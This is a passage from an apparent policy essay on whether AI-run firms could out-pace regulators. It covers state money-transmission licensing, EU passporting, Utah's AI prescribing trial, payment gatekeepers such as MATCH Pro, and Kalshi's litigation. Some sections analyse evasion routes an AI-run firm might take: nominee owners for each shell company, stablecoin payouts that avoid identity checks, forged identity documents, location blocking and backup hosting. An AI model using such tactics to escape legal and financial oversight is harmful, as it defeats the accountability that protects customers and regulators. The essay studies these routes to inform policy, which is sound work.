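The states have been making their rules more alike. CSBS's *Money Transmission Modernization Act (MTMA)* (2026) reports that 31 states have enacted the model law in full or in part, and that companies with a licence in at least one of these states handle 99% of reported money transmission. The model law's financial standards apply to a company's whole business, not just the part in the state that enacted them. But CSBS concedes that states have adopted and interpreted the law unevenly, and has set up a process for issuing common guidance.

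States also share some of the reviewing. One state checks the business plan, owners, finances and money-laundering controls, then certifies the result to the others, which check only their own extra requirements. Seven states started this in February 2018. The number had grown to 23 when CSBS published *23 States Join Multistate Licensing Agreement for Financial Services Companies*, and to 32 by January 2024, according to the State Regulatory Registry's *Multistate MSB Licensing Agreement Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). New York and Florida were not among the 32. Only twelve of the 32 can carry out the first review, because the others lack the legal power to run the criminal and credit checks on owners.

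The certificate is not a licence, and any state can still refuse to grant one, even over something the first state approved. The certificate lasts ninety days. If the company changes its business plan, owners or management chart before applying to the other states, it must be certified again or leave the programme. That would be awkward for a firm whose software reorganises itself, as Steve-001 did when it added a coordinating agent. In sixteen of the states, online applications must include audited accounts, so the firm also needs an accountant.

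Two of the programme's other conditions matter even more for the AI argument. Reviewers check every direct and indirect owner, so a company without members, such as Bayern's, would give them nobody to check. The registry also lists earlier unlicensed activity as a possible disqualification, so a money transmitter that opened before getting permission, as Uber did, could lose its easiest route to permission.

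Common rules give a firm that wants to open everywhere fewer different requirements to meet, and a flaw in the model law's wording could open 31 states to it at once. But they also make it easier for regulators to act together. In one case described by CSBS, states made a nearly insolvent nationwide transmitter stop trading and return customers' money. A single state can also affect a company's business elsewhere, so one that acts quickly can constrain a firm even if most are slow. Texas required a company in the Kraken cryptocurrency group to keep $48 million in capital regardless of where it operates.

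Federal law might eventually let firms avoid state licensing. A 2025 article in the National Law Review concludes that the new federal stablecoin law appears to free qualified issuers from state money transmitter licences, though they would still need approval under that law. The Congressional Research Service's *Telegraphs, Steamships, and Virtual Currency* describes an earlier proposal by a federal bank regulator to issue a kind of national licence, and warns that opponents might challenge the regulator's authority to do so.

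### One licence for thirty countries

The European Union lets a payment company enter many countries with one licence, an arrangement known as passporting. Under the EU's 2015 directive on payment services, a company applies to the regulator in its home country. It needs starting capital of €20,000 to €125,000, depending on the service, and managers whom the regulator considers fit for the job. The regulator has three months to decide once the application is complete. The company then tells the regulator which other countries it wants to serve. The regulator passes this on to those countries, which have a month to comment, and decides within three months of the company's request.

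A company can name the other 26 EU members, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway all at once. It could therefore open in thirty countries within days, lawfully and with every government's knowledge. Lawmakers intended this simultaneous entry because they wanted a single European market.

Passporting makes the choice of home country very important. A company can look for the most accommodating regulator in Europe, and countries that want the business have a reason to be accommodating, much as LoPucki feared with company registrations. The company also depends heavily on that regulator, because if it withdraws the licence, the company loses access to all thirty countries at once. British payment companies also lost this access when their passports ended at the end of 2020, after Brexit.

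The passport covers only the services the directive lists, and there is none for taxis. A separate EU law lets online services established in one member state operate in the others with few extra rules. Uber tried to rely on this law, but in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Uber provided transport, so each country could require its own licences. In 2019 the court ruled that Airbnb did provide an online service. France could not prosecute it for lacking an estate agent's licence, because France had not notified the European Commission of that requirement. The main difference was that Uber had more control over the local service. It selected the drivers and set at least the maximum fare, whereas Airbnb's hosts set their own prices. An AI-run firm entering Europe under the online-services law would have to give up much of its control over the local work.

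### Utah lets an AI prescribe, in stages

American states mostly license medicine separately, and Utah has begun to relax its rules for AI, one company at a time. On 5 October 2026, the Utah company Nolla Health announced that it had permission for its software to issue initial prescriptions for acne treatment. The company says no other state regulator has authorised this. An adult in Utah pays from $4.99 a month, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Ten to fifteen minutes later, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*).

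In the first stage, which covers 100 patients, two doctors independently approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients, the software prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, doctors check a monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement between the software and the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

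According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the permission covers only one named company, one product and one set of tasks, and the office can end it at any time for any reason. The software may prescribe only certain creams and other skin treatments, and must turn away or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected. Every prescription goes out under a human doctor's licence. The company needs insurance that covers the AI's mistakes, or enough money to insure itself.

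The signed contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for twelve months from the day the product becomes available, and the office may later grant two one-year extensions. Nolla could spend almost a quarter of its first year in the two stages with the heaviest review, even if it passes each at the earliest possible date. The contract leaves all other federal, state and local laws in place and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

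Even this cautious approach has drawn objections. Utah began with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". The office has tightened its agreement with Doctronic. All the drugs could previously move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs must reach 250 prescriptions before it can move.

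Utah uses these trials to learn whether it should change its rules, so a company that takes part is also practising a kind of regulatory entrepreneurship, but with the regulator's help. The trial produces evidence before many people depend on the product, and a simultaneous launch would skip that step.

Other states may offer similar trials. Arizona and Texas have created AI sandboxes and Wyoming is preparing one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Nolla would still have to negotiate with each state, because Utah's agreement doesn't bind the others. AI could draft the proposals quickly, but in Utah doctors and officials also have to review them, and most applicants revise theirs several times.

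### What officials can inspect and seize

It is difficult for a town to punish a business that has no property or staff there. Once the business has a van, a shop or an employee in the town, officials can take actions such as inspecting a kitchen, closing a building that breaks the fire code, impounding an uninsured vehicle or seizing unsafe stock. They need a legal ground for each action, but a firm that has found a gap in one licensing law still has to obey the general rules on fire safety, zoning, food, wages and traffic.

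Seizure also works against firms that hide their money. A company that has moved its profits elsewhere may leave a fine unpaid, but it loses the use of a $40,000 van the day a city impounds it. The firm may also lose the income the van would have earned, and it has a strong incentive to keep its other vans off the road.

Officials can also question, fine or arrest local workers. In June 2015 French police detained two Uber executives over UberPop. Within days, Uber suspended the service, which had also set off violent protests by taxi drivers. Officials could visit the staffed sites where Worldcoin, a digital identity project, scanned people's eyes.

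Landlords and vehicle laws often require insurance, and private insurers have their own reasons to question a business. An insurer may refuse one that lacks a licence or can't say who runs it. Ordinary car insurance often excludes paid driving, which was an early problem for ride-hailing drivers. An AI-run firm can fill in many insurance forms quickly, but a false answer on one could leave it without cover when it makes a claim.

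Physical work also slows a launch. Suppose each town needs twenty hours of on-site work to collect keys, install equipment and train somebody. Opening in 1,000 towns would take 20,000 hours. To finish in three eight-hour days, the firm would need about 830 people, all ready to start at the same time.

### Contractors and robots

An AI-run firm could avoid most of this by using contractors. Uber didn't need to buy cars because its drivers already had them, and it could recruit drivers in a new city through an app. An AI-run firm could do the same for cleaning, deliveries or repairs, which would leave no company property for the city to seize. Software could handle the interviews, schedules and payments.

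The risk, however, moves to people who can less easily bear it. A driver who loses a car for a week loses a week's income, and other drivers hear about it. The firm can promise to pay the fines, as Uber did in France, but it needs the money to do so, and contractors need to believe the promise. Courts can also rule that the contractors are employees, and the firm then owes the wages and taxes it avoided.

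Using robots avoids the recruiting problem but makes seizure a problem again. A delivery robot can't testify, quit or go to prison, but it is expensive property that any official can pick up from a public street. Somebody also has to ship, charge and repair it locally. Robots also tend to attract new licensing rules of their own.

Driverless taxis show how much damage one regulator can do to a company. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by the American company Cruise, and the robotaxi dragged the pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the state believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, although no other state had ordered it to. Its owner, General Motors, gave up on the robotaxi business in December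 2024.

### Six kinds of business

Exposure varies so much by type of business that a single answer for all AI-run firms would be misleading. The table ranks six types of business in the United States, roughly from least to most exposed.

| Business | Permission needed before opening | What officials can reach | Prospects for a quick launch everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online tutoring | Usually none beyond ordinary registrations | Little or nothing locally | Good |
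| Online shop with a few warehouses | Tax registration, and licences for some goods | Stock in a few places | Good for ordinary goods |
| App that finds local cleaners or drivers | Varies by trade, state and town | Workers and their vehicles | Mixed |
| Online prescribing | Licensed doctors in each state, and special permission if software decides | The doctors' licences | Poor |
| Money transmission | A licence in 49 states | Owners, bonds and the firm's assets | Poor, since it must wait for the slowest state |
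| Driverless taxis | Permits in many states | Vehicles, depots and staff | Very poor |

The first two businesses could open across the country in a week, mostly because the law already allows them, so they would gain little from a loophole or a bill to legalise them. The last three need so much permission that opening without it would put their staff, licences or vehicles at risk almost at once. The argument about AI-run firms is most plausible for the third kind, which is the closest to Uber. The legal position of such a business is often unclear, and it needs local people but few local assets.

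The ranking is rough, because a small change in what a business does can move it down the table. For example, a tutoring service that starts teaching schoolchildren in person may need background checks for its tutors, and an online shop that starts selling alcohol needs licences in many places.

### Obeying the law could get cheaper too

AI should help firms follow rules as well as get round them. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, predict that AI agents will do many compliance tasks cheaply, and perhaps faster and more reliably than people. Such agents could track changes in the law, turn them into company procedures, train staff, file reports and write to regulators. The paper is mainly about rules for AI developers, but its reasoning applies to other industries. It cites an estimate that financial companies in the United States and Canada spend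 $61 billion a year complying with financial crime rules alone.

If obeying the law costs less, firms should have less reason to break it. How much less depends on whether the expense came from the licences or from the wait for them. In an invented example, a firm would spend $5 million on licences and lose $3 million in profit during the year it waited for them. Opening without licences would cost it an average of $6 million in fines and legal fees, which is $2 million less than the $8 million cost of obeying. If AI cuts the cost of the licences to $2 million, obeying costs $5 million and becomes the cheaper choice. But if the year's wait costs $5 million instead of $3 million, obeying costs $7 million even with AI, and the firm still saves money by breaking the law.

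O'Keefe and Frazier name three things that AI agents would not make much cheaper: physical tasks, work that inherently requires a human, and waiting periods fixed by law. Money transmission and medicine involve all three. Software can fill in the forms for 49 states, but it can't provide the owners' fingerprints, the company's capital or a doctor's signature, and it can't shorten Utah's first stage to less than four weeks. Regulators could also become the bottleneck if cheap paperwork brings them ten times as many applications, so O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators automate some of their own work.

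One proposal is that some AI rules should take effect only once software can handle compliance at an acceptable price. A legislature could do the same for small businesses by delaying a new reporting duty until a cheap, reliable tool exists. Small firms would then have less excuse to ignore the duty, and large firms would lose some of the advantage their compliance departments give them.

Cheap compliance helps most when the law requires paperwork that an honest firm can supply. A small online shop that ignores sales tax rules in forty states because they are confusing would probably comply if software did it for $50 a month. Cheap compliance helps much less when the firm wants something no applicant can get, such as a licence that a city has stopped issuing. Many cities limited the number of taxis when Uber arrived, and New York still limits for-hire vehicles.

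## Payments, app stores and hosting

An AI-run firm may be able to operate in a city for months without permission, but the bank that handles its card payments can stop them the same day. App stores and hosting companies have similar power. These private businesses operate nationally or globally, so one refusal can affect every town where the firm has launched.

### One card payment

Suppose a customer pays $80 by card for a house cleaning booked through the firm's app. OCC's *Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook from a US bank regulator, describes what happens next:

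1. The app sends the card details to a processor, a company that handles card payments for businesses. The processor passes them to the acquiring bank, which has agreed to collect card payments for the firm.
2. The acquiring bank sends the request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the customer's card.
3. The customer's bank approves or declines the payment, and the answer returns by the same route.
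4. The customer's bank bills the customer and pays the acquiring bank through the network.
5. The acquiring bank sends the money, less fees, to the firm's account at its own bank.

Each party can refuse, with different results for the firm.

| Party | How it can stop the firm | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Closes the firm's account | Card payments, until it finds another processor |
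| Acquiring bank | Ends the contract or holds the money | Card payments, and perhaps its chance with other banks |
| Card network | Makes the acquiring bank drop the firm, under threat of fines | All payments on that network's cards |
| Customer's bank | Declines the payment | Sales to that bank's customers |
| Firm's own bank | Closes or freezes the account | Access to its money |

The acquiring bank has the strongest reason to be careful. A customer who paid for cleaning and never got it can ask for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. If the firm can't repay, the bank must, and it can remain liable for up to 180 days. For example, suppose a hypothetical company with $10,000 of its own opens in 1,000 towns, takes $3 million in its first month and collapses. If customers dispute a tenth of the payments, the bank loses about $290,000. So a bank that sees an unknown company suddenly taking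 money all over the country will probably hold some of it back or ask questions, even if the company has broken no law.

Banks are much worse at noticing that a business lacks a town's permit. Uber took card payments throughout its disputes with cities. Payment companies sort merchants by type of business, so they can enforce a rule about a whole type more easily than a rule about one place. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) require evidence for each country from some types of merchant, though not from house cleaners. A merchant that sells certain high-risk investments, such as binary options, needs a legal opinion from a reputable law firm in every country where it offers them, so opening in thirty countries on one day would take thirty opinions.

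### Identifying the people behind a company

A US rule from 2016 requires banks to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company opening an account, and one person with significant responsibility for running it, according to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Streamlines Customer Due Diligence Requirements*. The bank collects each owner's name, address, date of birth and an identification number, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). If nobody owns 25%, the company must still name someone who controls it. Bayern's company without members might exist in law, but it would need to name a human to get an ordinary bank account.

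In February 2026 the Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, relaxed the rule. Banks must now identify a company's owners when it opens its first account, when they have reason to doubt the ownership information they already have, or when their own risk procedures require it, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026). This spares one company repeated checks if it opens fifty accounts at the same bank, but does little for fifty new companies, because each is a new customer.

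The U.S. government has given up most of its own list of company owners. Supporters of the 2021 law that created the list hoped it would expose the abuse of shell companies, according to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. In August 2026 the Treasury made its 2025 exemption for American companies permanent and announced that it would delete what Americans had already reported (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, U.S. Treasury, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that only certain companies formed abroad and registered in the United States must still report. An investigator who finds 200 linked American companies may therefore have to get the owners' names from the companies' banks.

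Software can now do much of the work of opening an account. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announced that an AI agent could form a company in any US state and open its bank account in one conversation. The service comes from Meow, a financial technology company that works with two banks. Arvanaghi suggests forming a separate company for each new product or agent. By default, the agent can't move money on its own. Meow's *A Safer Model for AI-Assisted Business Banking* (2026) adds that an AI agent can't be the verified account holder or the accountable signer.

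These checks fail if the bank can't tell a real applicant from a forgery. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network warns that an AI agent could invent a name and generate a picture of a passport, or pay a stranger to apply. Like Hoel and Aguirre, he wants every company to have an accountable human, who would have to prove their identity in person. Officials would repeat the check whenever a company changed hands, so nobody could avoid it by buying a ready-made company. Each new company would require a visit to a police station or bank, which is a small burden for an ordinary founder but would slow a firm that wanted to form several hundred companies in a week.

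### Why a banned company can't simply start again

When an acquiring bank drops a merchant for certain reasons, it must warn other banks through a Mastercard database called MATCH Pro. The reasons include illegal transactions, fraud, insolvency and too many chargebacks. The bank has five days to add the merchant, and the entry stays for five years. Mastercard requires every acquiring bank to search the database before it accepts a new merchant. Most of these banks handle Visa payments too, so a listed business can lose access to both networks.

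A copied company has a new name and tax number, but the database also lists the old company's owners. A search reports a possible match if the two companies share a phone number, street address or website, or an owner's name, email address or Social Security number. It also finds names that sound alike, such as "Easy" and "EZ".

The database can also expose copies that are already trading. It keeps each bank's searches for a year and alerts the bank if another bank later lists a matching merchant. If a firm launches through 200 companies with the same owner and a bank drops one of them for illegal sales, the banks that serve the other 199 could all get an alert. A simultaneous launch makes this more likely, because none of the searches would be more than a year old.

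To avoid a match, the firm would need a different person for each company, with a separate address, phone number and email account. At $200 a month each, 200 people would cost $480,000 a year. Each would also have legal authority over an account that holds the firm's money, and some might take the money.

Mastercard lets a bank accept a listed merchant after looking into the case, and some processors specialise in risky customers and charge them higher fees. But Mastercard has made it harder for a bad merchant to get started. According to Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?*, since July 2026 banks have had to scan every new merchant's website before the first payment and check that the merchant isn't passing off another business's sales as its own. They must also investigate suspected scams within 72 hours, according to Equifax's *Beyond Compliance*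 (2026).

### The 2006 law against gambling payments

The United States has already tried to stop an industry by cutting off its payments. Online gambling took in $13 billion worldwide in 2005, half of it from the United States, as Laffey recounts in *Risky Business* (2008). Many of the sites were in places such as Antigua and Costa Rica, where American police couldn't close them. Jay Cohen, who co-founded one of the sites, returned to the United States to fight the charges against him and spent two years in jail, while his company kept taking bets.

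From 2003 the Justice Department pressed card issuers to refuse gambling payments, but customers switched to e-wallets, online accounts funded from a card or bank. Congress then passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006, which made it a crime to accept money for unlawful internet gambling (Rose, 2006). The act also required banks and card companies to block payments to an estimated 2,300 offshore sites (Mark, 2006, *Gambling Sites Folding U.S. Hand*). It exempted some domestic betting, including on horse races, and left other laws to determine which gambling was unlawful. Payment companies therefore had to work out for themselves which payments to block.

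The gambling companies listed on the London Stock Exchange left the American market at once. PartyGaming, the largest, lost 58% of its value in a day. The combined value of the listed gambling companies and their suppliers fell from £9.5 billion in June 2006 to about £3 billion a year later. American visits to gambling sites fell by 27% in the first month.

Privately owned sites, such as PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, stayed in the American market, and by June 2007 their American traffic had risen sharply. In October 2007, a year after the act, UltimateBet was still recommending Visa and Mastercard to American customers. New payment companies replaced those that left. According to Laffey, the act didn't cover cheques. Banks did not have to follow the detailed rules until 2010. Nobody knows exactly how much gambling continued, because the private companies published no results, as InformationWeek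 reported.

Offshore gambling continued largely uninterrupted until 15 April 2011, when federal officials shut down PokerStars and other poker sites, according to Batt (2021). Prosecutors alleged that the poker companies had disguised bets as purchases of jewellery, golf balls and other goods from invented online shops. Ten years later, illegal offshore sites were still thriving.

The act drove out the companies with the most to lose, which had public shareholders and well-known executives. Earlier in 2006, American police had arrested executives of two listed firms as they changed planes in the United States. The private sites had less to lose and carried on. An AI-run firm with no accountable human would have even less to lose, and software could create fake shops far more cheaply than the poker companies did.

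However, the gambling sites survived partly because gamblers were willing to go to some trouble to pay them. Someone booking a cleaner won't open an e-wallet to use an unfamiliar app when another app takes cards. Payment controls that let many poker payments through could still put a new firm with ordinary customers out of business.

### Agents that spend and companies that earn

Most payment systems built for AI agents in 2026 help software spend its owner's money. Mastercard wants shopping agents to use tokenised versions of people's existing cards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). A tokenised card has a substitute number, so the agent doesn't handle the real one. The customer's bank already knows who the cardholder is and bills that person.

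These payments are at an early stage. In September Visa's chief executive said that people had begun to use AI for shopping but not yet for paying, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). A month later, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected to double that number in the coming months, as PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports.

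None of this lets a company with no accountable human receive card payments. A shop that sells to an AI agent still needs an acquiring bank, which asks who owns the shop.

Software can create a stablecoin wallet, which works like an account on a blockchain, in seconds and without identification. Anyone can then send coins to it, and no acquiring bank can refuse or reverse the payment. An AI-run firm could earn money this way without giving anyone the name of a human. Payment companies are also linking stablecoins to ordinary commerce. Visa already offers payouts funded with stablecoins, and in September Mastercard and the blockchain company Alchemy announced a payment option for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026).

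Identity checks apply again when somebody changes the coins into ordinary money. A landlord or tax office usually wants dollars, and regulated exchanges must identify customers who sell coins for dollars. Customers who buy coins go through similar checks. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can also freeze coins in a particular wallet, and the 2025 federal stablecoin law requires the issuers it covers to be able to do so under a lawful order.

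A firm could partly avoid the exchange by paying its cleaners in stablecoins and letting them convert the coins themselves. The exchanges would then identify thousands of cleaners but not the firm. Investigators could trace the coins back to the firm's wallet and ask the issuer to freeze it, but they might never learn who controlled it. Banks and exchanges can also look for suspicious patterns. The consultancy KPMG lists several for AI agents, including money that moves rapidly in and out of high-risk exchanges and an account that becomes very active immediately after it opens. An honest firm launching in a thousand towns would also show that sudden burst of account activity.

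For now, a firm that took only stablecoins would have trouble finding customers, since few people pay for house cleaning in stablecoins. Hoel and Aguirre's proposal to cut M-corps off from banks could therefore hurt an M-corp badly even if its stablecoin wallet kept working.

### App stores, hosts and location

Apple and Google ask companies to prove that they exist before publishing an app, and can remove the app later. Uber took the threat of removal more seriously than it took many government orders. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Uber had secretly been identifying individual iPhones, against Apple's rules, and had made its app behave differently at Apple's headquarters to hide this from staff there. In 2015 Apple's chief executive threatened to remove the app, and Uber stopped.

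App stores let a publisher choose the countries where an app is available, but not the towns. A national regulator can therefore press for an app's removal from its own country's store, as happened with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, but a town would have to make the firm itself block users within the town limits. A phone's location is usually precise enough for that, but a website often has only the user's internet address to go by, which people can disguise. Location blocking can also help the firm, which could block users in a hostile town within minutes, avoid a lawsuit there and stay open in all the others.

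A firm can do without app stores if it runs its service through a website, but it still depends on a host, the company whose computers the website runs on. In January 2021, Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it because of violent posts. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with another host. An AI-run firm could recover much faster if it kept a copy of its website ready on another company's computers. The firm's language model supplier could also close its account, but the firm could switch to a model that anyone can download. Changing acquiring banks is harder, because the new bank will look for the firm in MATCH Pro.

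### The case against private gatekeepers

Private companies can act quickly, but they can also punish businesses that have done nothing illegal. An acquiring bank earns little from a small merchant and may have to cover its losses, so dropping a doubtful customer is often the safest choice. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reports that a bank listed a merchant in MATCH for fraud during a public controversy, although there had been no fraud. The bank eventually withdrew the listing and admitted its reason was purely reputational.

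A business in that position has few ways to defend itself. Mastercard's rules provide for early removal of an entry only if the bank reports that it made a mistake or if a merchant listed for poor data security fixes the problem. The bank has thirty days to answer a request for removal, and a new business that can't take cards may not last that long. A licensing board that closed a business would usually have to give reasons and allow an appeal to a court.

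American policy has recently moved towards protecting bank customers. The OCC's 2014 handbook listed damage to a bank's reputation as a risk of serving merchants, but in 2025 the agency stopped examining banks for reputation risk. An executive order that August directed regulators to act against banks that turn away lawful businesses for political reasons.

These changes could help an AI-run firm that relies on a legal gap. A bank has good grounds to drop a firm that breaks a clear rule, but a firm that uses a gap lawfully hasn't made any illegal sales. If its bank cut it off anyway, the bank would in effect be closing the gap before any legislature voted to.

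## What happened when firms launched everywhere at once

A simultaneous launch is supposed to leave regulators too little time to respond. Firms run by people have already launched this way, some deliberately and some because a website or app is available worldwide by default. Worldcoin, a project that scans people's eyes to prove they are human, opened in about 20 countries in July 2023. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot worldwide, and the American exchange Kalshi began offering contracts on sports results across the United States.

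People ran all three organisations, so none of these launches was a test of an AI-run firm. They tested only whether opening everywhere at once is enough to defeat regulators, and mostly it wasn't. In each case a government issued the first order within about two months. Kalshi kept operating much longer than the other two in places that had told it to stop, mainly because some federal judges accepted its legal argument.

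### Kalshi's federal argument

On Kalshi, a customer might pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a football team wins and nothing if it loses. State gambling regulators call this a bet, but Kalshi calls it a swap, a kind of financial derivative. The classification determines who regulates the contract, because states license gambling, while a federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), oversees derivatives exchanges.

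The federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware accepted Kalshi's argument in the Third Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (2026). It has four steps:

1. In 1974 Congress gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over futures trading on exchanges that the agency designates, to replace a patchwork of state rules. In 2010 it extended this to swaps.
2. The statute's definition of a swap includes a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".
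3. The result of a game has such consequences for sponsors, television networks, teams and others.
4. Kalshi has run a designated exchange since 2020, so states can't apply their gambling laws to contracts traded on it.

Kalshi's designation took a nine-month review, but after that it didn't need approval for each new product. A designated exchange can certify that a contract complies with federal law and then start selling it. The CFTC can ban contracts that involve gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest, but by April 2026 it had not used this power against any sports contract. A competitor began selling self-certified sports contracts in December 2024, and Kalshi followed a month later. One federal registration gave it access to the whole country, including states such as Utah that ban all gambling.

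Kalshi advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states", a slogan that appeals judges later quoted when they ruled against it, according to Front Office Sports (2026). Kalshi needed judges to see its contracts as swaps rather than bets, but the slogan described them as betting.

Gouker (2026) writes in *Kalshi, Utah, And The Consequences Of Playing Chicken With States* that before 2025 nobody really thought a nationwide sports betting exchange under the CFTC was possible. If the wording of the 2010 law permits one, Kalshi has found an unusually large legal gap; otherwise, it has been running an unlicensed gambling business in dozens of states.

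### Orders to stop and conflicting rulings

In March 2025, two months after the launch, New Jersey and Nevada each sent Kalshi a letter telling it to stop. New Jersey's law makes the conduct a crime, with fines of up to $100,000. Kalshi sued at once, and a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction, which barred New Jersey from enforcing its law while the case continued. Kalshi stayed open there even though the state's regulators had acted about as fast as anyone could expect.

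In April 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the injunction by two votes to one. New Jersey had warned that Kalshi's reading would put even bingo games under the CFTC. The majority called such scenarios far-fetched and noted that Congress had let federal agencies define swaps more narrowly. The dissenting judge conceded that sports contracts fit the plain words of the definition, but said courts should hesitate to displace state law in a field states have traditionally regulated. Kalshi's victory was limited because, to keep its injunction, the company had to show only a "reasonable" chance of winning, which in that court can be less than even.

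Other appeals courts then ruled the other way. In *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026), decided on 28 August, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously let Nevada enforce its gambling laws. *Federal appeals court allows Nevada to ban Kalshi and other prediction markets* (Stutz, 2026) reports that the judges rejected Kalshi's reading of the federal statute as "overly broad".

Four weeks later, the Sixth Circuit decided two appeals together in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026). A trial judge in Ohio had rejected Kalshi's argument, and one in Tennessee had accepted it. The appeals court ruled for both states on two separate grounds, and Kalshi has to defeat both to overturn the result. The court held that Kalshi had not shown that its contracts were swaps, and that even if they were, the federal statute did not displace the states' gambling laws.

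Maryland won in a fourth appeals court on 17 November, again by two votes to one. Raymond (2026), in *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*, reports that the two judges in the majority had different reasons and that the third thought the contracts were swaps. Kalshi said the decision showed that its opponents had no single coherent legal argument. That may be true, but a state can win with just one of the arguments.

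The lower courts have also mostly sided with the states. In August a federal judge refused to stop Connecticut from enforcing its gambling laws (Dawson, 2026, *Federal judge rejects Kalshi's bid to block Connecticut enforcement*). Gouker quotes the lawyer Daniel Wallach's tally, in which states and Native American tribes had won 44 contested rulings against prediction-market exchanges and lost six. The tally covers several companies and counts requests for injunctions, stays and similar orders, so one dispute can appear more than once.

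### Why Kalshi kept trading after it lost

The three appeals courts that ruled against Kalshi cover 18 states. Yet Levy (2026) reports in *Utah asks to drop charges against Kalshi and its founders* that Kalshi said it had halted trading only in Nevada and Utah, and partly in Michigan and Washington, as of late November.

The reason is that an injunction forces a state to leave Kalshi alone, but when Kalshi loses, the court doesn't order it to close. The state may then enforce its own law, but somebody there still has to bring a case and win it. On 17 February 2026 the appeals court refused to protect Kalshi during its appeal, and Nevada sued the company in state court the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Sued by Nevada After Ninth Circuit Clears the Way* (2026). By then Kalshi had been selling sports contracts for more than a year. A state with fewer lawyers, or less interest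 in gambling, could easily take longer to sue.

A firm that launches everywhere therefore still benefits somewhat from the number of jurisdictions, even when it has one legal argument and keeps losing, because it can stay open in each state until that state acts. But it also has to pay for the litigation, which for Kalshi spanned more than 20 states. A new AI-run firm would need enough money to last for years.

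### Growth during the litigation

Kalshi grew very fast while the courts disagreed. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that it set a daily record of $3.01 billion in trading on a Saturday in September 2026 and took $18.2 million in fees. It took another $17.6 million the next day.

The trading figure overstates the size of the business because volume counts each contract at the $1 it could pay, even if the customer bought it for less than a cent. Long-shot parlays, which pay only if several unlikely results all happen, accounted for 38% of that Saturday's volume, or about $1.1 billion, but customers had staked only $4.1 million on them. *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026) reports that such combination bets had made up 61% of the nearly $5 billion traded a week earlier, over the first full weekend of the football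 season. Professional investors have also started trading, but an economist quoted in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) thinks parlays explain most of the growth.

The fees are a better measure of what Kalshi gained by staying open. At that Saturday's rate, it took about eight minutes to earn $100,000, New Jersey's maximum fine. A state could charge many violations, but it would need a great many for the total fine to exceed Kalshi's profit from staying open.

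Investors seem to have agreed. In early November Kalshi announced that it had raised $1 billion at a $40 billion valuation (Dawson, 2026, *Kalshi raises $1 billion to continue financial exchange expansion*). By then it had lost in two appeals courts, and Utah had charged its founders with felonies less than a week earlier.

### Utah's criminal charges

Kalshi sued Utah in February 2026 to stop the state from enforcing its gambling ban, and lost in the trial court. On 28 October Utah's attorney general, Derek Brown, brought 14 criminal charges, 13 of them felonies, against the company and its two founders, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *After Kalshi pulls out of Utah, state moves to drop criminal charges* (2026). A court summoned the founders to appear in person. Kalshi halted trading in Utah on 23 November. The next day Brown asked the court to drop the charges, and said he would bring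 them back if Kalshi returned.

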